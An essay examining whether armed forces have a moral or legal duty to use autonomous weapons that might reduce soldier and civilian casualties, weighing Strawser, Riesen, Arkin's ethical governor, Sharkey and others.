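# Is there a moral duty to use autonomous weapons that reduce casualties?

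## Does the duty to protect soldiers extend from drones to autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments, campaigners and scholars have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban such weapons, mostly by asking what the machines might do wrong. Some philosophers and roboticists ask instead whether armed forces would have a moral duty to use a machine that could fight with fewer deaths than soldiers can. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders owe it to their own soldiers to use remotely piloted drones, and later writers have applied that reasoning to autonomous weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin focuses on civilians, whom he thinks autonomous weapons could spare.

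A human operator decides each attack by a remotely piloted drone. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the philosopher Erich Riesen on the Blog of the APA, distinguishes such drones from autonomous weapons using the four steps of an engagement: observe, orient, decide and act. Much modern weaponry automates three of these steps and leaves a person to decide whom to target. The US Navy's Aegis Combat System, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft, has a mode that automates all four while a sailor watches and can stop it. Israel's Harpy circles over a set area, searches for enemy radars and attacks them, and in at least one setting it does so without a supervisor or a radio link. This section counts both as autonomous weapons. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) starts from the US Defense Department's 2012 definition,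 which also includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. Harpy attacks only radars, however, and the moral dispute is mostly about weapons that would select people as targets.

The rules of war include distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, and proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Wood (2025) argues that distinction regulates the uses of weapons, not the weapons themselves, so it can limit where and when a commander releases an autonomous weapon without ruling out the technology. For example, a machine that cannot tell civilians from combatants might be lawful to use against warships on the open sea but not in a village.

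These rules mainly protect civilians. Commanders also have duties to their soldiers, which can conflict with protecting civilians. For example, bombing from a great height makes a pilot safer but may put the people below at greater risk. An argument based on soldiers' safety therefore needs different premises from one based on civilian deaths, even when both support using the same weapon.

### Strawser's argument for drones

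Strawser's paper, "Moral Predators", rests on his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Suppose X orders Y to accomplish a good goal, G. Other things being equal, X must then choose a means that is just, leaves the world no worse off and does not put Y's life at risk. X may put Y's life at risk only if doing so helps accomplish G in some way that safer means cannot.

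A bomb-disposal robot is the simple case. A squad that has to defuse a device in an empty street can send a technician in a padded suit or a robot that the technician steers from behind a wall. If the robot would do the job equally well, an officer who sends the technician risks a life without any benefit. If the robot's arm is too clumsy for the fuse, the exception applies and the officer may send the technician.

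Strawser's argument for drones has the same shape:

1. A commander who orders a just action must not, other things being equal, expose subordinates to lethal risk that the action does not need.
2. Flying a crewed aircraft over hostile territory exposes its crew to lethal risk, and operating a drone from far away does not.
3. In some just actions a drone can take the place of the crewed aircraft without significant loss of capability.
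4. In those actions there is no stronger reason against using the drone.
5. So in those actions the military has a duty to use the drone.

This duty is conditional, since it holds other things being equal and stronger reasons can outweigh it. Critics have questioned each of its conditions.

Strawser's conclusion covers only just actions, so he can agree with The Brooklyn Rail (2016) that an obligation to remove soldiers from danger looks less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective. This restriction excludes a good deal. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, the philosopher Harry van der Linden (2016) grants that ground troops hunting militants in Pakistan would have killed more civilians than American drones did, but he holds that the United States was justified in using neither. If he is right, the principle gave no reason to fly drones in that campaign, regardless of how many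 pilots they protected.

The drone must also be able to do the job while fighting within the rules, because Strawser's duty to protect lapses where protection would "interfere with the agent's ability to act justly". There would be no duty to use an aircraft that kept its pilot safe but hit the wrong houses.

Most of the disagreement is over the condition "other things being equal". One objection is that killing without risk is dishonourable. Van der Linden notes that Strawser has some sympathy with this feeling but denies that it amounts to a moral argument. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) recounts Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of moving warriors farther from their foes. A more serious objection is that safe wars are easy to start. Van der Linden points to the 2011 intervention in Libya, which needed no ground troops and which President Obama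 announced without seeking authorisation from Congress. Strawser replies that any large military advantage has this effect, and Dombrovszki takes up the same reply in defence of autonomous weapons. The reply is true and shows that drones are not a special case, but it does not show that the effect is harmless. The objection has little bearing on a commander choosing an aircraft for a mission, but more on a government deciding what kind of force to build.

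### Why Strawser stopped short of autonomous weapons

The principle is stated without reference to a human operator, so it seems to apply equally to a weapon that needs none. Strawser saw this in 2010 but rejected extending the principle to autonomous weapons. He wrote that the principle is strong but that other reasons can override it, and he found the principled objections to autonomous weapons strong enough to do so. Readers sometimes forget that he rejected the extension. In IEET's *The Ethics of A.I. on the Battlefield Are Less Clear-Cut* (2016), for example, the speaker recalls Strawser's paper as an argument for a moral requirement to deploy autonomous drones.

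Five years later, Strawser set out two objections of his own with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove and that would not also apply to peaceful machines.

The first is that machines cannot exercise moral judgment. John Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) reduces this argument to two premises. The first is that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could write such judgment out as an exhaustive list of principles, and the second is that nobody can. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the second premise by drawing on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that any code of conduct, however subtle, will eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Danaher doubts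 the first premise, because a machine can learn from large numbers of sample cases without anyone writing the principles down. His reply is stronger now than in 2015, because the most capable AI systems now get most of their behaviour from training rather than hand-written rules. Whether what they learn counts as moral judgment is a separate question, and the philosophers who tie judgment to consciousness would say it does not.

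Even if they are right, the machine might still make fewer mistakes overall, because a wrongful killing can also come from misreading the facts or acting too late. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with none that does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier for that judgment alone.

The second objection is meant to apply even in such cases. Just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, requires states to go to war with the right intention. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend this requirement to individual acts of killing in war. They ask the reader to imagine a sociopathic soldier who fights for a just cause, obeys orders and respects distinction and proportionality, but never sees the suffering he causes as a reason not to act. They argue that if it would be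 wrong to recruit an army of such soldiers, it is wrong to deploy autonomous weapons, which also kill without regard to moral reasons.

Driverless cars pose a difficulty for this objection, because they do not act for moral reasons either and may have to choose whom to hit. The three authors answer that cars exist for peaceful purposes and would rarely face lethal choices, while weapons would face them all the time. Dombrovszki finds neither answer sufficient. He replies to the second that only accidental killings of non-combatants should count, since combatants are legitimate targets, and that this makes cars and weapons more alike. His reply misses the example, in which the victims are enemy soldiers whom the rules of war allow the sociopath to kill. His better point is that a soldier acts on orders, so it may be enough that the commander who gives them has the right intention. A cruise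 missile has no reasons for anything, and few people think that this alone makes firing one wrong. The objection then depends on whether the choice of an individual target, which an autonomous weapon makes and a missile does not, must itself be made for moral reasons.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (Young 2022) starts from the fact that real soldiers do not always act as they ideally should, which further complicates the comparison. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had earlier written with Strawser, make a related concession in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They accept that the objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons "cuts both ways", because machines also cannot act for the wrong ones, such as hatred or revenge. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would favour the machine. The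 three then build a different case, based on the respect that combatants owe one another.

Even in 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote that the objection could be outweighed if machines were significantly better than soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes. They discussed a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Their argument counts against this mine but not against an ordinary one, since only the first chooses whom to kill, but they accepted that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement. In a note, they added that the principle of unnecessary risk has a clear analogue for fully autonomous weapons. They found such arguments compelling, though they did not pursue them. So Strawser's position had softened a little between the two papers. He does not appear to have published anything on autonomous weapons since.

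### Riesen's extension to mind and conscience

Riesen takes up the argument for autonomous weapons that Strawser left alone. He thinks Strawser skewed the analysis by counting only lethal risk, since soldiers also come home with depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. His extended principle says that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary moral, psychological or lethal risk, where moral risk is the risk of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful death. He applies the principle to autonomous weapons that follow the laws of war at least as well as the average human-operated system. He argues that such weapons would lower all three risks, and would lower them further than any other feasible means. He concludes that anyone who accepts Strawser's case for drones ought to accept autonomous weapons too, once engineers have solved the technical problems. He presents this as a reason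 not to ban the weapons now, and one that objections must outweigh, but he does not claim that it settles the matter all things considered.

There is some evidence for the psychological part. Olsthoorn reports that drone crews may suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something one believes wrong. He cites Peter Lee, a former air force chaplain who studied British crews of the Reaper drone and found that they can be more emotionally involved than the crew of a jet flying low over the enemy. But autonomy may not be the only remedy. Shorter shifts, better treatment and more careful selection might also reduce the harm, and if they did, the risk would not make an autonomous weapon necessary. Military plans also keep people involved. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander 2025) describes the development of these weapons as aiming at teams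 that combine a machine's precision with a human's grasp of the situation, and a soldier in such a team would still be close to the killing.

Riesen illustrates moral risk with a thought experiment. A drone strike would kill three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to strike, or a panel of eleven people (four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders) votes on it. Both are equally likely to decide correctly. Riesen prefers the panel because, if the strike is wrong, eleven people share the blame. He compares blame to pain, arguing that it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred, because the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity.

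The argument depends on blame being divided among the people who share a decision. Suppose the burden of blame grows with the square of the blame, and the total blame is 1. A lone commander then has a burden of 1. If eleven people each carry one eleventh of the blame, each has a burden of 1/121, for a total of 1/11. But blame often does not divide this way. Someone who joins ten others in voting for a wrongful killing may be as guilty as if they had decided alone. If each member of the panel carries the full blame, their burdens total 11, and the lone commander was the better choice.

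Blame is also useful because it makes people careful. Riesen accepts that diluting responsibility might make drone pilots kill more readily, but answers that it cannot change how a machine behaves. It could, however, change how people design, test and release the machine, and on his own account those people would carry much of the blame. Van der Linden already complains of "bureaucratic killing" by drone, in which operators, analysts and superiors each feel only partly responsible. *The New Way of War* (Gross 2016) cites some accounts in which a single Predator or Reaper needs about thirty people to operate it and another eighty to analyse the data it sends back. If spreading responsibility were a benefit, drones would already provide much of it. The argument from blame looks like the weakest part of Riesen's case.

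His reply on moral judgment is better. He says an autonomous weapon extends the agency of the people who build and use it, and is not itself an agent that needs a conscience. Those people can decide in advance what counts as surrender or how much harm to civilians is acceptable. Only testing can then show whether a machine carries out those decisions reliably. This answers much of the 2015 paper, if those people can foresee the situations the weapon will meet. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument from blame, because the more an autonomous weapon is an extension of the commander who releases it, the more responsibility that commander keeps for its killings.

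### How much safety does autonomy add?

Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* also argues from soldiers' safety, faulting the Pentagon's policy for never mentioning a moral imperative to use autonomous weapons to protect American troops. How much protection these weapons would give depends on where the troops are. Riesen himself asks whether it can get any safer than bombing the enemy from a bunker in Nevada. The force of the principle of unnecessary risk depends on the difference in risk between the two means being compared. Replacing a crewed bomber with a drone takes a pilot out of the reach of enemy fire, but replacing a drone flown from Nevada with an autonomous one removes almost no lethal risk, because almost none was left. In that setting, Riesen's argument has to rest on psychological and moral risk, where it is least secure.

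Many drone pilots work closer to the fighting than Nevada. The United States has stationed operators in Iraq, and van der Linden suggests deliberately moving operators nearer to their targets so that enemies who strike back at them do not hit American towns. In the war in Ukraine, pilots of small drones work close enough to the front for enemy forces to hunt them. A weapon that these crews could launch and leave would remove a real danger of death, so the original principle begins to apply even without Riesen's additions.

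Jamming changes the comparison more because it can rule out remotely piloted drones. Gross asks whether an army with a duty to use drones should call off an attack when the defender jams their radio signals, or turn to crewed aircraft and unguided bombs. An autonomous weapon that needs no radio link is another option. The comparison is then with a crewed aircraft, as it was when Strawser made his argument in 2010, and the reason to spare the crew is just as strong. But the jamming that disables the drone also prevents anyone from calling the autonomous weapon back. The case for using one is therefore easiest to accept for something like Harpy, which attacks radars in a limited area, and harder to accept when the targets are people among other people. The principle also applies only to how a just mission is carried out, so if no available means can do it justly, the army can still call off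 the attack.

### A legal duty, and who bears the risk

There is also a legal argument for a duty to use drones. Gross, a professor of law, finds no treaty or custom among states that requires their use, but he derives the duty from general principles. Besides observing proportionality, an attacker must take all feasible precautions, including in its choice of weapons, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If an attacker has a drone that would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, choosing a cruder weapon looks like a failure to take a feasible precaution.

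What is feasible depends on what a state has, so the duty would fall more heavily on rich militaries than on poor ones. It would also vary with the target. Precision is legally unnecessary against troops in open country with no civilians near. In a city, an unguided cannon can sometimes be more accurate than a laser-guided missile, because dust and glass scatter the beam. Gross would therefore let the duty develop case by case instead of writing it into a treaty. He acknowledges that a duty to use drones might imply a duty to develop them, or even to share them with other states, and that it might tempt a state to avoid buying drones to escape the duty. Most weapons law restricts what states may use, and a rule requiring them to use a weapon is harder to define.

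Gross's duty is to protect civilians, whereas Strawser's is to protect soldiers. Drones can serve both duties. Olsthoorn explains that an aircraft with no one aboard can fly lower and slower than a crewed one, so its operators see more. But he also cites as a warning the 1999 air war over Kosovo, in which NATO lost nobody and about 500 civilians died. About 35 per cent of the bombs and missiles were precision weapons, and the military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this risk transfer, meaning that an army protects its own people by moving the danger onto the local population. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians, and Gross notes that how much is still disputed.

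Drones weakened that trade-off by taking the pilot out of danger while keeping a person watching the target. An autonomous weapon could bring it back. If the soldier taken out of danger is also the person who would have noticed children in the courtyard, protecting that soldier gets civilians killed. Strawser's principle forbids this because the means of protecting soldiers must neither violate the demands of justice nor make the world worse. Riesen tries to prevent it by requiring that the machine follow the laws of war as well as the average human-operated system. A duty to protect soldiers therefore cannot support using autonomous weapons until there is evidence about how those weapons affect civilians.

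## Would autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians?

The casualty-reduction claim is that autonomous weapons would kill or injure fewer people, especially civilians, than the available alternatives. Arkin, whose research at the Georgia Institute of Technology was partly funded by the US Army, made the best-known case for it in a 2009 book and again in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thinks soldiers follow the laws of war poorly, and partly for that reason he expects that machines could eventually follow them better, though not perfectly.

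### Arkin's case

Unlike a soldier, a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it cannot tell whether someone is a fighter, even if waiting gets it destroyed. Engineers can also build it without the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. It may carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine their data faster than a person could. Arkin adds that a robot working beside soldiers could report their abuses, which might deter some of them.

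He also hopes that machines can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew mistook the climbing airliner for a descending fighter, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the climb. But machines also misidentify targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen.

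Several of these advantages do not depend on autonomy. A remotely piloted drone can carry the same sensors, and its operator can also wait before firing, being in no danger from the people on the screen. Autonomy adds speed and removes the operator's emotions and expectations. Arkin's argument is therefore much stronger when autonomous weapons are compared with frightened infantrymen than when they are compared with drone crews.

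His evidence about soldiers comes from a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office ran in Iraq in 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to the Army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben 2007). About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

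These answers are disturbing, but they don't cover killing, since "mistreating" meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. A soldier who says that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents may never act on it, and one who has murdered a civilian has good reason to hide it even in an anonymous survey. The answers also can't show how many civilian deaths were caused by soldiers who broke the rules and how many by soldiers who followed them and made a mistake.

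The survey does support a link between stress and abuse. Respondents with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. But soldiers' behaviour can also improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports on a brigade in Iraq whose officers led discussions of war-film clips for 60 to 90 minutes. After the training, the share of soldiers reporting needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed, and the smaller fall in hitting and kicking could be chance. Even so, the result weakens Arkin's pessimism about reforming human behaviour, and a fair comparison would set autonomous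 weapons against soldiers who have had good training.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues designed a software component to keep a machine within the laws of war. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it works in six steps:

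1. The control software identifies a target and proposes an attack. A person must already have authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Other software has to say whether the target is a combatant, and how certain it is.
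3. The governor checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the orders for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It then looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one it does not fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
5. It estimates the damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon.
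6. If it finds an acceptable option it permits the attack. Otherwise it blocks the attack and reports the reason.

The governor permits an attack only if the certainty that the target is a combatant meets a threshold set before the mission, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected harm of the best option is within the limit for a target of that military importance. The prototype rated importance from 1 to 5, allowing no harm to civilians at 1 and even a high level at 5. The designers made up these limits for the demonstration. In a real war, a person would have to decide how much civilian harm to allow for each kind of target before the software could apply this rule.

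The team built the prototype in a simulator and demonstrated it on an imaginary aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft detected enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

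Both scenarios began with a confident and correct identification of the enemy. They show that software can apply rules to a scene that someone has already described accurately, which is useful but the easier part of the problem. The governor blocked an attack on the funeral because of the funeral's location. If the mourners had been civilians in an open field, their safety would have depended on the software that identified them for the governor.

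Arkin acknowledges this. His 2010 list of "daunting problems" includes telling combatants from noncombatants, turning the laws of war into a form a machine can use, and making clear who is responsible. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the work "baby-steps". In a collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he judged that ethical software for the battlefield was probably still a decade or two away. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, but better general abilities do not show how a weapon would perform among civilians in a war.

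### Telling civilians from fighters

Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, has chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and ethicists that campaigns against autonomous weapons. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) dismisses the governor as a "back-end system" that relies on information from systems nobody has yet built. He argues that robots lack the sensors to separate civilians from combatants and the common sense to understand a situation. They also lack a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, because the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. His example is Harpy, which can find a radar but cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

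The objection about definitions is weaker than it was, because a machine can learn from examples, as Danaher argued about moral principles. But people still have to label the examples, and they find the hard cases hard too. From the air, a farmer carrying a rifle to guard his animals looks much like an insurgent. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that a soldier can tell a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter only by understanding their intentions, "something a robot could not do". That claim is too strong for future machines, and soldiers often misread intentions as well. An ICRAC page, *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, records the opposing view that even a limited ability to discriminate might reduce harm.

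Sharkey's point about proportionality has held up better. He says software can help with the easy problem of choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the damage. In a strike near a school with 200 children, this might mean that 50 die instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve. Arkin's governor does not solve that problem, because it applies limits that people have entered in advance.

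Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, debated Arkin in a computing journal in 2015. Both treat a reduction in civilian deaths as unproven, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Goose concedes that nobody has proved a technical solution impossible, but he says that nobody has proved one possible either and that governments should act before the harm occurs (republished by Human Rights Watch, 2015). Arkin (2015) prefers a moratorium until researchers know whether the machines can reduce civilian deaths, and he says he would not oppose a ban if they cannot.

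Goose also shares the worry that safe wars are easy to start, and he fears that the weapons could spread to repressive governments and armed groups. Total deaths depend on the number of attacks as well as the deaths in each, so if an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians per attack but armies attacked three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin's argument is almost entirely about how a weapon behaves in a given attack.

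### Places with few civilians

Telling civilians from fighters is much less of a problem where there are few civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, concedes that targeting is easier at sea, in the air or against tanks. Arkin's own proposals are narrow. In 2015 he recommended the weapons for tasks such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He wanted them to work alongside soldiers in wars between states, not against insurgents, and he wanted people to be able to override them.

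In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Nathan Wood argues that critics demand more of these weapons than the law does. When armies fight each other openly, attacking equipment mostly requires recognising objects such as tanks and jets, and uniforms make soldiers easier to identify. The law also requires soldiers who want to surrender to express it clearly, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands, so attackers do not have to guess their intentions. Wood says that some existing autonomous systems can recognise such signals.

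Wood argues persuasively that the rule of distinction does not outlaw autonomous weapons as a whole, but one lawful attack can still kill more civilians than another. He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks. Using it might be lawful if the target were important enough, no more discriminating weapon were available and the expected harm to civilians were not excessive. He also points out that the legal standard depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker, so it is lower for a pilot than for a soldier in the trench who can see that an enemy is badly wounded. If the standard is also lower for a weapon that detects less, compliance with the law is a poor measure of lives saved.

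Another problem for Arkin is that the settings where an autonomous weapon is least likely to hit civilians mostly have few civilians to save. His evidence of abuse comes from Iraq, where American troops were fighting insurgents who lived among the population, but he would keep autonomous weapons out of that kind of war. His machines would therefore not replace the soldiers in the survey.

### How armed forces come to kill civilians

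Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, used classified records to compare strikes by remotely piloted drones and by crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties. He and Sarah Holewinski, who led an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, attributed the gap to the extra training that pilots of crewed aircraft had received in avoiding civilian harm. Outsiders cannot check whether the two kinds of aircraft flew similar missions. If they did, the result counts against part of Arkin's case, because drone crews did worse even though they had nothing to fear from the people below and could watch a target for hours.

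The comparison involved no autonomous weapons, so it cannot show how they would perform. Lewis's later work at CNA on the causes of civilian deaths may be more useful. He found that in American operations, forces repeatedly mistook civilians for fighters or attacked a real military target without noticing that civilians were nearby. These failures of perception and judgement can happen without anger or cruelty.

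Before the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the crew and analysts followed an aid worker's white car for hours, believing it carried a bomb. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other errors. This is close to Arkin's scenario fulfilment, and a machine that reassessed the evidence might have done better. But a machine given the same wrong intelligence might also have followed the car and fired.

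The answer to Arkin's question depends on why soldiers kill civilians. If the main cause were anger and revenge, replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would prevent most of these deaths, even if the software recognised targets no better than a person. Lewis's work suggests that mistaken identification is a bigger cause, at least for American forces in recent wars. An autonomous weapon would then save lives only if it identified people better than soldiers do, and Arkin assumes this ability in his design for the governor.

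Fear and misidentification overlap. When a car approaches a checkpoint too fast, a soldier may shoot the family inside because he has seconds to decide and thinks the car may carry a bomb. Arkin's argument is strongest here, because a robot could let the car come closer. However, a robot that a soldier operated from behind a wall could do the same.

The evidence from Ukraine is far more recent, but it is also mostly about piloted weapons. According to UN human rights monitors, short-range drones killed 577 civilians there in 2025 and injured 3,288, more than double the toll of 2024. Most of these drones carry cameras that let the operator see the target until shortly before impact. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in the Kherson region, and called the killings crimes against humanity. Better target recognition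 would not have prevented those deaths. An ethical governor might have refused the attacks, but an army that wants to kill civilians can leave the governor out or change its rules.

Wood notes that the war has brought many increasingly autonomous systems into use. In one common setup, an operator picks the target and software steers the drone for the last stretch, so that jamming cannot stop it. Because a person has chosen the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The UN's figures group drones by range, not by how they are guided, so nobody can tell from them whether software made the attacks more or less dangerous to civilians.

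A direct test would compare autonomous weapons with piloted drones on similar missions, with similar intelligence and an independent count of the dead. Lewis's study has roughly this design but compares a different pair of weapons. The test should also include piloted drones with software that warns the operator about civilians, since Arkin himself welcomes systems that advise soldiers instead of replacing them. If those drones killed as few civilians as the autonomous weapons, the lives saved would be due to better recognition of civilians, and armies could get that benefit while a person still decided whether to fire.

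## If fewer civilians died, would there be a duty to use them?

Even if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same job, an army would not necessarily have a duty to use it. The army might be free to use either, or killing by machine might be wrong for a reason unrelated to how many people die.

### A case for permission

Arkin argues mostly from the number of deaths. Many philosophers of war object that a smaller total does not always justify what an army does to the people it endangers. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) accept this and still defend autonomous weapons. They ask whether each person at risk could reasonably accept that risk. If country B attacks country A with autonomous weapons, they argue, the risk of wrongful death for A's civilians must be lower than it would be if B sent an all-human force, and as low as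 technology allows.

They explain the reasoning with an example that they take partly from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them can be expected to die. A government can reduce the danger in several ways:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Does anyone's risk rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | No |
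| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 | Yes, fivefold for 1 million people |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | No |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 | No |

Policy F saves nine more people than E by putting a million people in more danger than before, and they can fairly object. Under G nobody is worse off, although some gain more than others. H is fairer than G and saves as many people, so a government should choose H if it can.

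Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons resemble policy G. The weapons remove all risk to B's soldiers and reduce the risk to A's civilians. Nothing like H is available, because the technology takes the soldiers off the battlefield but leaves the civilians there. Rejecting the weapons because the gains are unequal would keep civilians in greater danger.

This argument works only if every group of civilians becomes safer. Suppose a weapon makes fewer errors overall but often mistakes farmers carrying tools for fighters. Total deaths might fall while the farmers' risk rose, as in policy F. Simpson and Müller's own reasoning would then count against the weapon.

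Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the right standard is never to kill civilians deliberately or negligently, rather than soldiers' actual record. An army that wrongfully kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. Soldiers seldom meet this standard, but it is reasonable to demand it of them because they have the power and freedom to comply. If a commander cannot reasonably expect a machine to comply, Sparrow thinks only someone who cares only about the number of deaths could defend using it.

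Perfection is a sensible standard for judging a soldier after a killing, but it is less useful to a commander who has to choose between two imperfect forces and knows that some soldiers will break the rules. If sending a machine that will probably make three wrongful attacks is negligent, it is hard to see why sending soldiers who will probably make six is not. In *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*, the law professor Yuval Shany (2024) likewise argues that the machine should be compared with a realistic human being, with the usual biases and frailties.

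Sparrow has a better point about consent. Some defenders of drones report that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. Sparrow replies that people who can only choose who will endanger them have not freely consented to either danger. This is also a problem for Simpson and Müller, who compare autonomous weapons to a dam that protects a valley from floods but might burst. The villagers benefit as long as the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods were. But nature causes the floods, whereas the army offering the safer weapon is itself the source of the danger. The harm its soldiers would do is therefore a fair baseline only if the army would be justified in attacking with them.

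### From permission to duty

Simpson and Müller argue only that using autonomous weapons can be permissible, and they add that meeting their two conditions does not settle whether it is right all things considered. But one of their premises suggests a duty. They hold that anyone who imposes a risk on other people must take all reasonable precautions for the safety of each. If an army is going to make a justified attack anyway and could spare civilians by using an autonomous weapon it already has, using it looks like a reasonable precaution. The usual excuse for not taking more care, that more soldiers would die, does not apply, because the weapon protects soldiers too.

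The law has a similar structure. Gross based a duty to use drones on the rule that attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. This rule, in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, applies even when the expected harm is proportionate.

Some lawyers argue that using autonomous weapons may become a legal obligation once it is clear that they protect people better than soldiers do. Shany reports this claim, citing the legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen, but does not adopt it. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than soldiers, though they accept that a dramatic reduction in harm could override their objection. In an interview for Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Shany said it was not yet clear whether military AI produces better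 outcomes, and that an army would have to be "very certain" of less harm before switching to it.

Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), comes closer to asserting a duty. He writes that refusing to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm "may also constitute a form of dirty hands", meaning that a commander who refuses shares the guilt for deaths he could have avoided. Filler applies this even to AI that is less proven than the human alternative, if it is more precise and the army constrains it rigorously. But he also says commanders must not use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the given setting, and that a simpler, more predictable system may be better. These views are consistent only if constraints such as a small area and a narrow class of targets make up for the missing track record.

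A duty also needs stronger evidence than a permission does. A commander might reasonably try a weapon that is probably a little safer for civilians, but it would be unfair to blame another commander for refusing it on the same evidence.

### Better than every alternative

Under Article 57, an attacker must compare the autonomous weapon with everything else it could feasibly use. Simpson and Müller's comparison with an all-human force is therefore too narrow to establish a duty to use the weapon. Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher in a town. It expects an infantry assault to kill six civilians and an autonomous weapon to kill three. If a remotely piloted drone with the same sensors and recognition software would also kill three, the army has a duty to avoid the infantry assault but no duty to choose the autonomous weapon over the drone. If the drone's operator would catch one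 of the software's mistakes, reducing the deaths to two, the army should use the drone.

The duty favours an autonomous weapon only if the autonomy itself saves lives. It might do so where jamming prevents the use of a remotely piloted drone, or where a rocket would hit a crowd before an operator could respond.

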